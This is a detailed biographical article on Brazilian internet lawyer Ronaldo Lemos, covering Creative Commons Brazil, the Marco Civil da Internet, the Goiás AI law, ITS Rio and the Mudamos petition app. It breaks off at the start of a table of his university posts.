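# Ronaldo Lemos: Brazilian internet lawyer, founder of institutions and technology commentator

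## How did Ronaldo Lemos become an internet lawyer and bring Creative Commons to Brazil?

Ronaldo Lemos (born 1976) is a Brazilian lawyer, academic and broadcaster who specialises in technology. He led the introduction in Brazil of Creative Commons, a set of standard copyright licences. He also helped start the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users, companies and the state. He is important in Brazilian technology policy because he has often helped draft the rules and then argued for them in public.

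### Training and first work

Lemos comes from Araguari, in the state of Minas Gerais, and studied law at the University of São Paulo (USP). He started work in telecommunications law in 1996, at about 20. In 2001 he went to Harvard for a master's degree (LL.M.), and he later completed a doctorate at USP.

Biographies of Lemos, including Platform.coop and CopyrightX's *Ronaldo Lemos*, tend to list his three degrees without dates. In his preface to *O que é Creative Commons?* (2013), a guide by his FGV colleagues Branco and Britto, he writes that he studied in the United States in 2001–02, so he probably received his master's in 2002. He must have earned his first degree before leaving Brazil in 2001. He had his doctorate by May 2005, since he signed his essay *Creative Commons, mídia e as transformações recentes do direito da propriedade intelectual* (2005) as a Harvard master and USP doctor.

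At Harvard he worked at the Berkman Center for Internet & Society, a research centre on internet law. Lawrence Lessig, one of the founders of Creative Commons, had recently left the centre, and Jonathan Zittrain and Charles Nesson were studying how digital technology affected copyright. Lemos kept this connection when he returned to Brazil. In 2002 he helped found FGV Direito Rio, the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university and research foundation. The following year he founded the school's Center for Technology and Society (CTS), which he directed until 2013, when he left to co-found the institute ITS Rio.

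One of his first projects at the school was a seminar with the Berkman Center in March 2003, which brought Lessig to Brazil. The timing was lucky because Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had just become president, and his new culture minister, the musician Gilberto Gil, was already interested in digital culture. According to Lemos, the seminar laid the basis for Creative Commons Brazil.

### How a Creative Commons licence works

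Under Brazilian copyright law, anyone who wants to copy or adapt a protected work needs the author's prior and express permission, outside a short list of exceptions. A musician does not give that permission just by putting a song online. A Creative Commons licence grants it to everyone at once, in standard terms.

Gil's song "Oslodum" is the best-known Brazilian case. According to Creative Commons' *Brazil Re-cap* (2004), Gil signed a licence called Recombo while the song played over the loudspeakers at the public launch in Porto Alegre in June 2004. Lemos had announced that afternoon that Recombo was the new name for the organisation's Sampling licence. It lets other people cut pieces out of a recording and use them in new work, so a producer who wanted a few bars no longer had to find the rights holder, ask and agree a fee. Gil kept his copyright, and anyone who went beyond the terms would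 still infringe it.

Most authors need only a standard licence, which they choose by answering two questions on the Creative Commons website. The first is whether others may use the work commercially. The second is whether others may make new works out of it, and the options are yes, no, or yes if they share the result on the same terms. The possible answers lead to six licences, all of which require credit to the author. The most open, Attribution or CC BY, permits commercial use and adaptation. The most restrictive, CC BY-NC-ND, permits only non-commercial copying of the unaltered work. Each licence comes as a full legal text, a one-page summary for lay readers and a snippet of code that displays the right symbol on a web page.

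The permission is worldwide, free of charge and non-exclusive, and it lasts as long as the copyright. A user who breaks the terms loses it automatically. Under CC BY the author also gives up royalties on the permitted uses, including those that would come through ECAD, the central office that collects fees for public performance of music in Brazil. According to Branco and Britto, ECAD therefore may not charge a venue that plays a song released under CC BY.

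### Adapting the licences to Brazilian law

American lawyers had written the Creative Commons licences for American copyright law. Brazil follows the continental tradition of authors' rights, in which the author keeps certain moral rights, such as the right to be named, whatever happens to the economic ones. The licences therefore needed adapting to Brazilian law as well as translating. In August 2003 Creative Commons (2003) announced that FGV would do this, with Lemos as project lead. Brazil was the third country to join, after Japan and Finland.

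The work took about a year and was partly public. Creative Commons' *Atribuição* (2003), a Portuguese draft of the non-commercial, share-alike licence, appeared on the drafters' public mailing list that October. Intellectual property lawyers also discussed the project in sessions organised by the Brazilian Intellectual Property Association.

The licences raised two legal questions in Brazil, whether a public licence is a valid contract and how it affects moral rights. The Civil Code lists the usual contracts, such as sale, lease and loan, but not public licences. Branco and Britto rely on article 425, which lets parties make contracts that the code does not list as long as they follow its general rules, including good faith. The licences do not affect moral rights or the exceptions that the law gives every user. Branco and Britto were analysing version 3.0, which the CTS adapted in 2010,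 but both questions apply equally to the 2004 text.

Version 2.0 for Brazil went live at the start of June 2004, and Creative Commons' *CC-Brazil!* (2004) thanked by name FGV and Lemos, who had led the team effort. At the launch, before about 1,000 people at a free software conference, Lemos presented two explanatory cartoons that he had translated with Carlos Affonso de Souza, Bruno Magrani and Jorge Rosa. He told the audience that Creative Commons suited Brazil because it echoed Tropicalism, a movement of the 1960s and 1970s that mixed high and low culture, native and imported. Gil, one of the movement's leading figures, was still on his way from a cabinet meeting in Brasília.

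As an artist, Gil licensed his own work under Creative Commons, and other musicians followed, including the rapper BNegão and the band Mombojó. As minister, he opened a debate within the government about copyright, and his ministry licensed the content of its website. The state broadcaster Radiobrás was another early user, and the city of São Paulo later licensed the teaching materials it wrote for its public schools. In 2007, Gil wrote that such licences would not solve every copyright problem and might not suit every creator.

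Government software needed a different licence. The usual licence for free software is the GNU General Public License (GPL) of the Free Software Foundation, an American non-profit. It lets anyone run, study and change a program, and requires anyone who distributes a changed version to pass on the same freedoms. Lemos translated and adapted the foundation's licences under an agreement between the foundation and Brazil's National Institute of Information Technology. The resulting CC-GNU-GPL combined the GPL with the Creative Commons format and gave federal bodies a legal basis for releasing programs they had paid for.

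Creative Commons started iCommons in 2003 as a programme to bring its licences to other countries. iCommons later became a separate organisation, and Lemos served as its chair. The CTS hosted the iSummit, iCommons' international meeting, in Rio in 2006.

### The argument of 2005

In 2005, Lemos published *Direito, Tecnologia e Cultura* ("Law, Technology and Culture"), which is about the mismatch between copyright law and digital technology. His essay of May that year makes a short argument on the same theme, using mostly American examples.

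He argues that for most of the twentieth century the law kept some balance between authors' rights and society's interest in the circulation of works. From the 1990s, legislators and judges shifted that balance towards the owners of content. The Audio Home Recording Act required makers of digital tape and MiniDisc recorders to block serial copying, and neither format became popular. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) made it a crime to help break electronic locks. Edward Felten, a Princeton professor, then faced legal threats for publishing research on copy-protected CDs, and American police arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, over software that opened e-books on Linux. Another bill, the INDUCE Act, would have made anyone who contributed to infringement liable for it, which might have included the makers of CD burners and iPods.

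That bill was central to his argument. A firm at risk of such liability would need the content industry's approval before selling its product, so an old industry would set the technical standards of the new one. Lemos thought the content owners kept winning because the companies behind the internet had scattered interests and could not agree on a common position. In his view, authors gained little from the new rules, which narrowed the channels through which works reached the public, made the works more expensive, and benefited intermediaries instead.

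He concluded from this that Brazil should fill the new digital channels with its own music, games and images while those channels were still open. Creative Commons licences would help the material spread, and artists would earn from concerts, ringtones and merchandise. Brazil could not afford to imitate China, which was financing films to rival Hollywood's, and it should not wait until everyone had a computer, since Brazilians already had 60 million mobile phones. Lemos cited the rock band Marillion, which had raised about $1.36 million from fans for an album it had not yet recorded.

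The essay is a polemic and is imprecise in places. Lemos placed the DMCA after the court rulings against MP3.com and Napster, but Congress passed it in 1998, before both rulings. He also took comfort from American decisions that had let file-sharing services such as Grokster continue, but the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster the next month. The economic argument is the weakest part. Marillion had built its following during years on a major label, so its success is weak evidence of a beginner's chances. Lemos anticipated this objection and answered it with the example of Einstürzende Neubauten, a German band that was also already known. He conceded that licences alone would not solve the problems he described.

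### Tecnobrega and Overmundo

Belém, the capital of the Amazonian state of Pará, offered a better test because musicians there had built a music business without record labels. Tecnobrega is electronic dance music that grew out of *brega*, a sentimental popular style. Producers make it on home computers, often by reworking foreign hits without paying for the rights. Crowds hear it at parties run by *aparelhagens*, large travelling sound systems with their own DJs and light shows. Musicians gave their recordings to street vendors who also sold pirated discs. Lemos told Splinter that the musicians were in effect saying to the vendors, "Sell my music and make me famous."

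In 2006 FGV, Overmundo (a culture website that Lemos had helped to create) and FIPE, an economic research institute linked to USP, surveyed this market as part of a project on "open business" models in Latin America. The team drew on law, economics, anthropology and communication studies, and combined quantitative work with qualitative. Lemos and Oona Castro turned the research into a book in 2008, *Tecnobrega: o Pará reinventando o negócio da música* ("Pará reinventing the music business"). Gabbay (2007), in *O tecnobrega no contexto do capitalismo cognitivo*, reported the main figures while the study was still in press:

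| What the survey measured in Belém | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Sound systems in operation | about 700 |
| People whom the sound systems employed directly | more than 4,000 |
| Turnover of the whole market | about R$8 million a month |
| Part of that turnover passing through street vendors | at least R$1.745 million a month |
| Artists who supplied street vendors directly | 51% |
| Artists who thought the vendors good for their careers | 59% |
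| Average monthly income of singers and of sound systems | more than R$1,600 |

The minimum wage in 2006 was R$350 a month, so the average singer was doing fairly well by local standards. Most of the money came from live performance, and the discs served largely as advertising. That supports Lemos's claim that a music scene can pay people even when nobody enforces copyright. But musicians earned only 46% of their total income from tecnobrega, compared with 72% for DJs, and an average doesn't show how unevenly the money was distributed.

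A survey of one city at one moment cannot show that free copying *raised* anyone's income, or that the model would work for music that isn't tied to dance parties. Tecnobrega artists also relied on melodies that other people had written and labels had made famous. The study does not test Creative Commons itself, because the trade relied on informal habit and on tolerated piracy rather than on written licences.

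Others have taken a less favourable view of the same scene. Sant'Ana (2013), in *Debates sobre o tecnobrega*, traces the "new business model" idea to a 2003 newspaper article by the anthropologist Hermano Vianna, who worked with Lemos on Overmundo, so the idea predates the survey. Her main criticism is that the model itself makes work insecure by shifting costs and risks onto artists in the name of creativity. Lemos and Castro mention insecure work but blame it on the established industry's failure to recognise the circuit, and they recommend closer ties between the two. Sant'Ana cites the journalist Wladimir Cunha, who met the composer of one of the hits of 2007 and found him in hardship, having gained little from the song. The musicologist Paulo Murilo Amaral objected that Lemos and Castro had put the emphasis in the wrong place. He thought a cosmopolitan local culture had produced the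 business model.

The two authors described tecnobrega as a market with ordinary commercial motives, never as a revolt, and said it differed from the record industry mainly in how it treated copyright.

Overmundo, a more deliberate experiment, was an early Brazilian collaborative website. Users contributed material on the country's culture, which the site published under Creative Commons licences. In 2007 it won the Golden Nica, the top prize of the Austrian digital arts competition Prix Ars Electronica, in the digital communities category. RightsCon's *Ronaldo Lemos* calls him a founder and credits him personally with the prize. In the 2013 preface, Lemos says more modestly that Vianna founded the site "with my participation".

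### Objections, and the ministry's change of mind

The licences drew steady criticism, especially over music, because so much of a composer's income comes from royalties that are collected collectively. Branco and Britto's book answers the common objections one by one. They were not neutral, since ITS Rio (2017), in the English edition, presents the book as the work of the Creative Commons team in Brazil.

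They reply to the charge that Creative Commons is against copyright by saying that the licences depend on it, since only a copyright holder can grant one. Critics also say that licensed authors can no longer earn from their work, and they reply that authors may always sell it, even where others may too. They argue that songwriters who assign their rights to a record company are worse off, citing Roberto Carlos and Erasmo Carlos, two of Brazil's most famous songwriters, who had to fight EMI in court to recover their own songs. Lemos answered in 2005, and again in 2013, that nobody has to use the licences.

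Irrevocability is a harder objection to answer, because authors who change their minds cannot withdraw permissions they have already given. Branco and Britto defend the rule with a hypothetical case in which São Paulo licenses its textbooks, a second city lawfully adapts them and licenses the new version, and a third city uses that version. If São Paulo could then revoke its licence, the third city would be infringing São Paulo's rights while obeying a valid licence from the second. The reasoning is sound, and the rule protects users. It does less for a young musician who signs away royalties on a song that later becomes a hit, and pointing out that the choice was voluntary is a good answer only if the musician understood the terms.

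However they are drafted, the licences also cannot cover rights that the licensor does not hold. A photographer put a picture of a 15-year-old girl on the photo site Flickr under CC BY, which licensed his copyright but not her right to her own image. The picture ended up in an advertising campaign, and her legal guardians sued both the user of the photo and Creative Commons.

People who wanted copyright law itself to change had a quite different complaint, that voluntary licences only soften a strict system and let the owner decide by how much. Lemos's colleagues did not really dispute this, and they also supported reforming the statute.

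The project's sharpest setback came from the culture ministry, which had been its chief ally. In January 2011 Ana de Hollanda became culture minister under President Dilma Rousseff and removed the Creative Commons licence from the ministry's website. The ministry replaced it with a sentence allowing people to reproduce its content if they cited the source. Branco and Britto misdate the removal to January 2010; Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Creative Commons licenses gone from Brazilian government site* (2011) is dated 24 January 2011.

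Branco and Britto cite that sentence in answer to critics who said that Creative Commons added nothing because Brazilian authors could always give permission in their own words. The sentence did not make clear whether "reproduce" included publishing a text on another website, or whether users could adapt it. The ministry later rewrote the notice to exclude commercial use but still left both points open. Branco and Britto ask how millions of individuals could write clear permissions if a ministry could not. Creative Commons' *Brazil*, the local project's own history, attributes the reversal to a political shift. That shift did not reach the whole government, since the official blog of Rousseff's presidency kept using a Creative Commons licence.

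## What part has he played in writing Brazil's technology laws?

In January 2011 the Ministry of Justice was finishing a bill whose central idea came from Lemos. The bill became the Marco Civil da Internet, and admirers often call him its creator. In 2025 he helped shape the state of Goiás's law on artificial intelligence (AI), which he presented as Brazil's first. Both claims need some qualification.

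### The cybercrime bill

In the 1990s and 2000s, Brazil's Congress treated computer use mainly as a matter for criminal law. Its main proposal, PL 84/1999, passed the Chamber of Deputies in 2003 and went to the Senate, where Eduardo Azeredo became its rapporteur, the member who reports on a bill and can rewrite it. Brito Cruz's law dissertation (2019), based on interviews and on comments sent to the Marco Civil consultation, traces how the bill changed. In 2006 Azeredo wanted internet users to register in person with their access provider, with copies of their documents. In 2007 he replaced this with a requirement that providers report users' possible offences. The version the Senate passed in 2008 would have required access providers to keep records of users' activity for three years and to pass on complaints of possible crimes confidentially.

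Lemos objected in an article for the news portal UOL in mid-2007. He argued that Brazil should first create a civil framework for the internet, with rights and duties for users, companies and the state, and only then decide what to punish. Serpro's *Fórum debate falta de leis para internet e TV digital* quotes him making the same point at a free software forum: "Without having made the civil rules, we are already making the criminal ones."

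He and his colleagues at the CTS later argued in more detail that the bill was so broad and imprecise that it would cover trivial, everyday conduct, and that entrepreneurs would not innovate without clear civil rules that let them predict their legal position. One clause made it a crime to obtain data from a network without the rightful holder's authorisation, where this was required. Opponents pointed out that a browser copies every page it opens into the computer's memory, so visiting a website might count.

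Deputy Julio Semeghini defended the bill, arguing that rejecting it would further delay criminal penalties for harmful conduct that the Federal Police had identified. Other supporters wanted Brazilian law to match the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime.

Lemos's article attracted little attention at first, and other people built most of the opposition. The publicist João Caribé had campaigned against the bill since 2006. In 2008 he and two academics, Sergio Amadeu and André Lemos, organised an online petition, which had 5,000 signatures on 8 July, 25,000 three days later and 160,000 by December. Amadeu also popularised the bill's nickname, "Digital AI-5", after the 1968 decree with which the military dictatorship suspended civil liberties. When the Chamber held a hearing that November, Amadeu, a consumer group's lawyer and two deputies all took up the idea of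 a civil framework.

President Lula criticised the bill at the same free software forum in June 2009 and told the Ministry of Justice to prepare an alternative. The Ministry of Communications would have been the more usual choice, but its minister, Hélio Costa, had supported Azeredo's bill as a senator.

### The consultation of 2009–2010

The ministry's Secretariat of Legislative Affairs, under Pedro Abramovay, decided to consult the public online. It brought in the CTS through a technical cooperation agreement in the second half of 2009. Some accounts date this partnership to 2007, apparently because of confusion with the article.

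According to Guilherme Almeida, the secretariat's chief of staff, the ministry's IT department expected to need two and a half years to launch a website. Almeida set up a blog on a Ministry of Culture platform instead, and the consultation opened on 29 October 2009. In the first phase people discussed general questions under three headings: individual and collective rights, the liability of intermediaries, and guidelines for government. In the second, in April and May 2010, they commented on a draft bill article by article. Brito Cruz counted the participants:

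| Participants | First phase | Second phase | Both phases, each counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 118 | 152 | 254 |
| Organisations | 15 | 35 | 43 |
| Brazilian diplomatic missions | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 133 | 221 | 331 |

His text gives 245 for the second phase, but the separate groups add up to 221, which fits his overall total. The diplomatic missions sent descriptions of foreign laws at the government's request and gave no opinions.

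Participation in the consultation was narrower than the usual count of about 2,000 contributions suggests. Two enthusiasts posted 541 comments, though Brito Cruz found that they had little influence on the final text. Companies mostly sent their views by email, and organisations in general tended to wait until the last days, when others had little chance to reply. Only about a quarter of Brazilian households had internet access at the time.

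Still, the public debate changed the bill. The first draft made a platform liable if it received a complaint about a user's post and failed to take the post down. Marcel Leonardi, a legal scholar, objected that platforms would remove anything anyone complained about to avoid the risk of damages. He wanted platforms to be liable only if they disobeyed a judge.

Marcelo Thompson, another jurist, proposed a compromise. The platform would forward the complaint to whoever posted the material, and anyone who chose to defend the post would take on full responsibility for it. Much unlawful material would then disappear without a lawsuit, because nobody would defend it. Thompson's scheme largely answers Leonardi's worry about posts whose authors are willing to defend them, but it does less for authors who are afraid to reply or never see the message. The ministry sided with Leonardi and rewrote the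 clause during the consultation.

### Congress, and the question of authorship

The government sent the bill to the Chamber in August 2011. Its rapporteur, Alessandro Molon of the Workers' Party, held more hearings around the country and produced several versions of a substitute text. *Tabela comparativa da redação das versões do Substitutivo do Dep. Alessandro Molon* (Pimenta, Wagner and Canabarro, 2014) compares them. In late 2012 Congress passed a package of cybercrime laws, including Azeredo's bill without its most disputed parts, and postponed the vote on the Marco Civil, which was due the same day. So Brazil did make its criminal rules first, although they were much milder than the ones Lemos had opposed.

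Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance gave the Marco Civil new urgency in 2013. The government tried to make companies keep servers in Brazil, but Congress dropped the requirement. Lemos told Zero Hora (2014) that this was an improvement. President Dilma Rousseff signed the law on 23 April 2014. According to Index on Censorship (2014), the law's three main themes are freedom of expression, privacy and net neutrality, which requires network operators to treat all traffic alike.

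Lemos came up with the idea of a civil framework, as the officials and researchers whom Brito Cruz interviewed broadly agree. The CTS and the ministry drafted the text together. Almeida, speaking for the ministry, says that the CTS researchers were "literally consultants" and that the ministry always had the final word. This probably understates the CTS's role, since regular meetings between the two teams shaped most of the text, although the ministry alone settled the most controversial points. Lemos also had at least eight colleagues on the CTS side, including Carlos Affonso Souza and Pedro Mizukami, and Paulo Rená Santarém, who ran the consultation day to day, worked for the ministry. Mizukami would even credit Azeredo with starting the process, because Azeredo's bill provoked it.

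Lemos (2012) himself wrote in Folha de S.Paulo that the ministry had conducted the consultation, and he described Molon's hearings as a further round of it. Minozzo (2016) called him "one of the fathers" of the law in a profile, which is about right. "Creator" is fair for the idea of the law but too strong for its text.

### Article 19 and the STF

The clause that the ministry rewrote in 2010 became Article 19, under which a platform owes damages for a user's post only if it disobeys a specific court order to remove the post. The user is liable either way, and the platform may still remove posts under its own rules.

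In January 2007, before the law existed, a court order led providers to block YouTube for many Brazilians because someone had uploaded a video of the model Daniella Cicarelli and her boyfriend on a beach. ITS Rio's *Direito e Internet no Brasil* (2018) uses the case to show that Brazil had no agreed rule on who was responsible. Under the ministry's first draft, YouTube would have been liable if it refused Cicarelli's request to remove the video. Under Article 19, it would have owed damages only if it disobeyed a court order to remove that particular video. Cicarelli might have relied on the exception in Article 21, which requires only a notice from the person shown when the material contains nudity or private sexual acts, though YouTube could have argued that acts on a public beach are not private.

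Lemos defended the bill in 2012 by arguing that Brazilian courts were curbing free expression and that the country was suffering from the lack of a Marco Civil. The argument is slightly odd, because the rule leaves the decision to judges. Its strength is that the rule removes the threat of damages over posts no judge has yet examined, a threat that gives platforms a reason to delete lawful speech. Eight years later, he joined the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions.

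Critics of the article thought it put the burden on the wrong person. Thompson warned that it would slow the removal of unlawful material and flood the courts. Some participants in the consultation wanted platforms to be liable for everything their users posted, arguing that platforms profit from the activity and should bear its risks. Several state courts had already accepted that view, but the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, had rejected it.

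The STF, the supreme court, took up the question in a case about a woman who had found a fake Facebook profile in her name. The facts suited Thompson's argument well, because an impostor is unlikely to come forward and defend the profile. On 26 June 2025 the court ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional, because it did not give enough protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Until Congress passes a new law, the following rules apply:

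- A platform may be liable if it receives a notice about a post that is criminal or otherwise unlawful and leaves it up.
- The court-order rule survives for offences against honour, such as defamation, and for email and private messaging.
- Platforms are presumed liable for unlawful material in paid advertisements and in posts that networks of bots spread artificially.
- For the gravest material, such as child sexual abuse and incitement to suicide, platforms must act without waiting for a notice. They are liable for systemic failure, so a single post that slips through is not enough.

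The court therefore moved much of the law back towards the first draft's notice rule. It kept Leonardi's rule for defamation, where platforms are least able to judge whether a claim is true and powerful people have the most to gain from silencing critics.

### Copyright, data protection and connected devices

Biographies credit Lemos with smaller parts in three other national measures. He drafted a bill on collective copyright management that a parliamentary inquiry adopted in its report on ECAD, the music royalties office. This led to Law 12,853 of 2013, which put ECAD under closer public supervision. The lawyer Danilo Doneda conceived the data protection law of 2018, while Lemos coordinated the academic team that helped the federal government gather public comments on it. From 2016 Lemos worked with the consultancy McKinsey and the telecommunications research centre CPqD on a study of the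 Internet of Things, meaning everyday and industrial devices that exchange data over a network. The government used this study as the basis for its national plan, which it issued by decree in June 2019.

### The Goiás AI law

The Goiás law began with a public consultation that ITS Rio ran with Abranet, an association of internet companies. Lemos was its chief coordinator. The official record names only the governor, Ronaldo Caiado, as the bill's author. The state assembly passed it unanimously, according to an opinion piece in O Popular, and Caiado signed it on 19 May 2025.

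The official text, Estado de Goiás' *Lei Complementar nº 205, de 19 de maio de 2025* (2025), is mainly a policy for promoting AI. Private companies may develop and use it for any lawful purpose. Public authorities may not presume that a lawful technology is risky while it is in development or not yet in use. PL 2338, the main federal bill on AI, would instead place detailed duties on suppliers and operators. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists Lemos as a speaker on self-regulation at a hearing on that bill.

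The law's most distinctive rule, in Article 4, requires the state government to prefer open software and open-source models, which others may download, run and modify, in all its AI projects. The responsible body must give a technical justification for choosing anything else. Article 15 envisages the same preference in public purchasing, except where a preliminary study shows that open models are lacking or inadequate. Under Article 57, officials must also submit exceptions to the state's AI ethics body for an opinion before they go ahead.

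This procedure could be demanding, but the law does not define how much a developer must publish for a model to count as open. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets others run it but does not show them its training data. The stated reasons for the preference are competitiveness, security, technological sovereignty and auditability. Yet Article 7 allows algorithmic audits only when absolutely necessary, which weakens the auditability rationale.

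People who use public services have firmer rights. They can ask for the factual reasons behind an AI-assisted decision and appeal to a human. For essential services, a human must review the decision before it takes effect.

The law makes AI an elective subject in state schools or a theme within other subjects, especially mathematics, science, computing and the humanities. It also amends the state's education statute to include the basics of AI in compulsory subjects. Pupils should begin computational thinking in their first school years and learn basic cybersecurity before secondary school. The education department must run a programme called IA nas Escolas ("AI in Schools") and report on it every year, but the programme first needs a decree, a public consultation and the approval of the state education council.

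Data centre operators must give priority to renewable energy, especially biomethane, a gas made from organic waste that a farming state can produce locally. The government may offer tax breaks to companies that run mainly on it. The law also promises data centres priority in environmental licensing, but it sets no minimum share of renewable power.

The ethics body, the Núcleo de Ética e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial (NEI-IA), is part of the governor's general secretariat. It is formally advisory and its members are unpaid, but it regulates the state's "sandbox", a scheme for testing new AI products under lighter rules, and certifies autonomous agents that have been through a similar scheme. It must also monitor whether departments follow the preference for open models.

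Estado de Goiás' *Decreto de 15 de outubro de 2025* (2025) appointed ten full members, five from public bodies and five from outside the state. They include Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, with his colleague Celina Bottino as an alternate. Both sit as AI specialists and do not formally represent the institute. Lemos is not a member. The appointments bring in people who know the law well, but they also mean ITS Rio staff help judge a policy their own institute helped design.

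### Was it the first, and was it within the state's powers?

The title of a column by Lemos (2025), *Goiás Approves the 1st Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Act*, is not literally true, because Ceará had already passed a law on responsibilities and guidelines for AI systems, Law 17,611, in 2021. The Goiás law is far broader, with 79 articles covering public services, schools, research, health and energy, so "first comprehensive state law" would be easier to defend. The Goiás law has already influenced a bill in Maranhão, whose opening follows it closely (Assembleia Legislativa do Maranhão, *Projeto de Lei*, 2025).

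The more serious doubt is whether a state may legislate on AI at all. Brazil's constitution reserves some subjects to the federal government, including civil law and *informática*, or computing. Oliveira (2025), in *Nota Técnica Lei Complementar estadual nº 205*, gives the state attorney general's reply that Goiás kept to subjects open to states, such as education, research, the environment and its own administration, and left liability for harm caused by AI to federal law. He adds that the STF presumes a state law valid where no federal law conflicts with it or covers the whole subject.

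That is convincing for schools, public purchasing and research grants, but less so for the articles that bind private companies. Anyone who runs an autonomous agent outside the sandbox must provide human supervision and periodic independent audits, and makers of devices with built-in AI must use strong encryption and automatic security updates. Oliveira discusses civil law but not the federal power over computing, which is the more obvious obstacle to these rules. He also maintains that a later federal law would leave the Goiás law fully valid. This is too confident, because where both levels may legislate, new federal general rules suspend any state rule that contradicts them.

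The appointment of the NEI-IA, the best-documented step in carrying out the law, came late. The body was supposed to approve its internal rules within 90 days, by mid-August 2025, but the governor did not name its members until October. *Inovação tecnológica em Goiás*, an academic analysis, assesses the law favorably but finds that it still lacks concrete ways to carry it out and evaluate it. The state must hold a public review of the policy's results after four years, in 2029.

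Lemos was also the main architect of a second Goiás law of 2025, Law 23,597, which created a state authority and a development fund for critical minerals such as rare earths and niobium.

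## Which institutions has he founded, taught at and advised?

Lemos coordinated the Goiás consultation for the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), which he founded in 2013 with Sérgio Branco and Carlos Affonso Souza. Since then he has taught at universities in three countries, sat on the boards of several foreign organisations and been a partner in two law firms, often holding these roles at the same time.

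### ITS Rio

All three founders came from FGV. Branco taught at its law school from 2006 to 2013, according to the University of Geneva's *Sérgio Branco*, so he left in the same year as Lemos. Souza had worked with Lemos on the Creative Commons licences and the Marco Civil. In ITS Rio's *Annual Report 2016* (2017), Souza dated the group's first work together to 2003, ten years before the institute existed. ITS Rio therefore largely continued the founders' work at the CTS, although the CTS itself carried on at FGV.

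The institute is a non-profit association with charity status in the United States under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which makes it easier for American foundations to support it. The UN Economic and Social Council has given it special consultative status, so it can attend some UN meetings and submit statements.

Much of ITS Rio's work is applied research aimed at regulators. In 2015 the telecommunications agency, Anatel, considered disconnecting mobile phones it had not approved. ITS Rio and Access Now, an international digital rights group, objected that this would cut off many poorer Brazilians, who often had no other internet connection. They also warned that checking every handset's serial number would create a huge database that the state could use for surveillance. Anatel replied that it was still studying the matter and would inform users before it acted. That year the Lemann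 Foundation, a Brazilian education charity, also asked ITS Rio to coordinate a plan for connecting public schools. The institute then identified schools that should already have had broadband under an existing federal programme, and asked Anatel to supervise the contract more closely.

ITS Rio also runs online courses, including a Brazilian version of CopyrightX, Harvard's copyright course, and holds free public talks on the balcony of its office. Its more recent publications include a design for a Brazilian AI safety institute.

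Its money comes from foundations, companies and course fees. Grantable's *Instituto De Tecnologia E Sociedade*, which draws on US tax filings, reports revenue of $2.06 million in 2023 and $3.08 million in 2024, against expenses of $2.45 million in 2024. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $167,900 for a 2023–24 project on how AI rules could take account of local values and cultures. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS)* records larger grants of $575,000 in 2017 and $900,000 in 2019 from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

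ITS Rio's *ITS's Guidelines and Independence* (2017) bars any funder from providing more than 20% of the budget. The second Luminate grant would have exceeded that limit if the institute had received it all in one year on a budget of about $2 million, but grants of this size usually cover several years, so the figure does not show a breach. The rules also forbid funders to interfere in projects and require an unpaid board and a yearly outside audit.

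Lemos, Branco and Souza each signed the 2016 report as founder and director. Lemos is now chief scientist, a role concerned more with research than administration. The 2024 tax filing lists Branco, Souza and Celina Bottino as statutory directors but not Lemos, which is consistent with that change.

### Mudamos

Mudamos ("We change") is the institute's best-known product. It began in 2015 as a website for debating public policy and drew more than 2,500 contributions on political reform and public safety in its first year. In April 2017 ITS Rio launched it as a phone app for signing citizens' bills, funded by the 2016 Google Impact Challenge, a prize usually put at R$1.5 million. Santos (2024), in *Ciberdemocracia e lei por iniciativa popular digital no Brasil*, describes the prize as the app's only source of funding.

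Brazil's constitution lets citizens propose a federal bill if 1% of voters sign it. The signatures must come from at least five states, with at least 0.3% of the voters in each. With the 2018 electorate, that meant 1,473,063 people. Campaigners collected these signatures on paper, and according to ITS Rio's *Mudamos*, nobody had ever verified them for any bill. Instead, a member of Congress had to adopt and present each bill.

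To sign a bill on the app, a voter first registers with a taxpayer number, full name, date of birth and voter number, and confirms a mobile phone by text message. For each signature, the app generates a pair of cryptographic keys and uses the private key, which stays on the phone, to sign a short digital fingerprint of the voter's data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered it since. The app accepts one signature per taxpayer number on each bill.

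ITS Rio publishes the lists of signatories with some personal details hidden, and gives the full data to the legislature. Every day it records the lists on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. Each block in the ledger contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who wanted to remove an old signature, including ITS Rio, would have to recalculate all the later blocks.

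Registration is the weaker point, because the cryptography shows which phone signed but not whether the person holding it owns the voter number. The app sends users who have forgotten their number to the electoral court's website to look it up, so the number is hardly secret. Certificates from ICP-Brasil, the state's digital identity system, would be stronger evidence because an authorised body checks the holder's identity first. But very few Brazilians had one, and requiring one would have defeated the purpose of the app. Paper signatures are no safer, since officials can only compare handwriting one sheet at a time.

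In 2017, João Pessoa, the capital of Paraíba, became the first city to adopt the Mudamos app, and residents used it to support bills on urban transport. Campaigners in the Federal District used it to collect some of the signatures for *Câmara mais barata* ("A cheaper chamber"), a bill to cut the cost of the district's legislature. The legislature refused the bill in 2019 because some signatures lacked a taxpayer number, address or voter number, and because the app did not use ICP-Brasil.

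ITS Rio went to court, arguing that the legislature had shelved the bill without examining it. The court found that the legislature had followed its procedure and dismissed the case as moot. It did not decide whether signatures from an app are valid. Santos thinks they are, because neither the constitution nor the 1998 law on citizens' bills requires paper.

By 2020 ITS Rio had stopped accepting Mudamos proposals from individuals, because they had struggled to attract signatures, and worked only with organised groups. This moved the app away from the idea that any citizen could start a law. There is no reliable public count of how many people used Mudamos, and no clear evidence that any bill signed on it became law.

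### University posts

Biographies of Lemos use "visiting professor" and "visiting researcher" loosely. CopyrightX calls him a visiting professor at Oxford and Princeton, but other accounts call him a researcher there. The table uses the more cautious title where accounts differ.

| Dates | University | Kind of post | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
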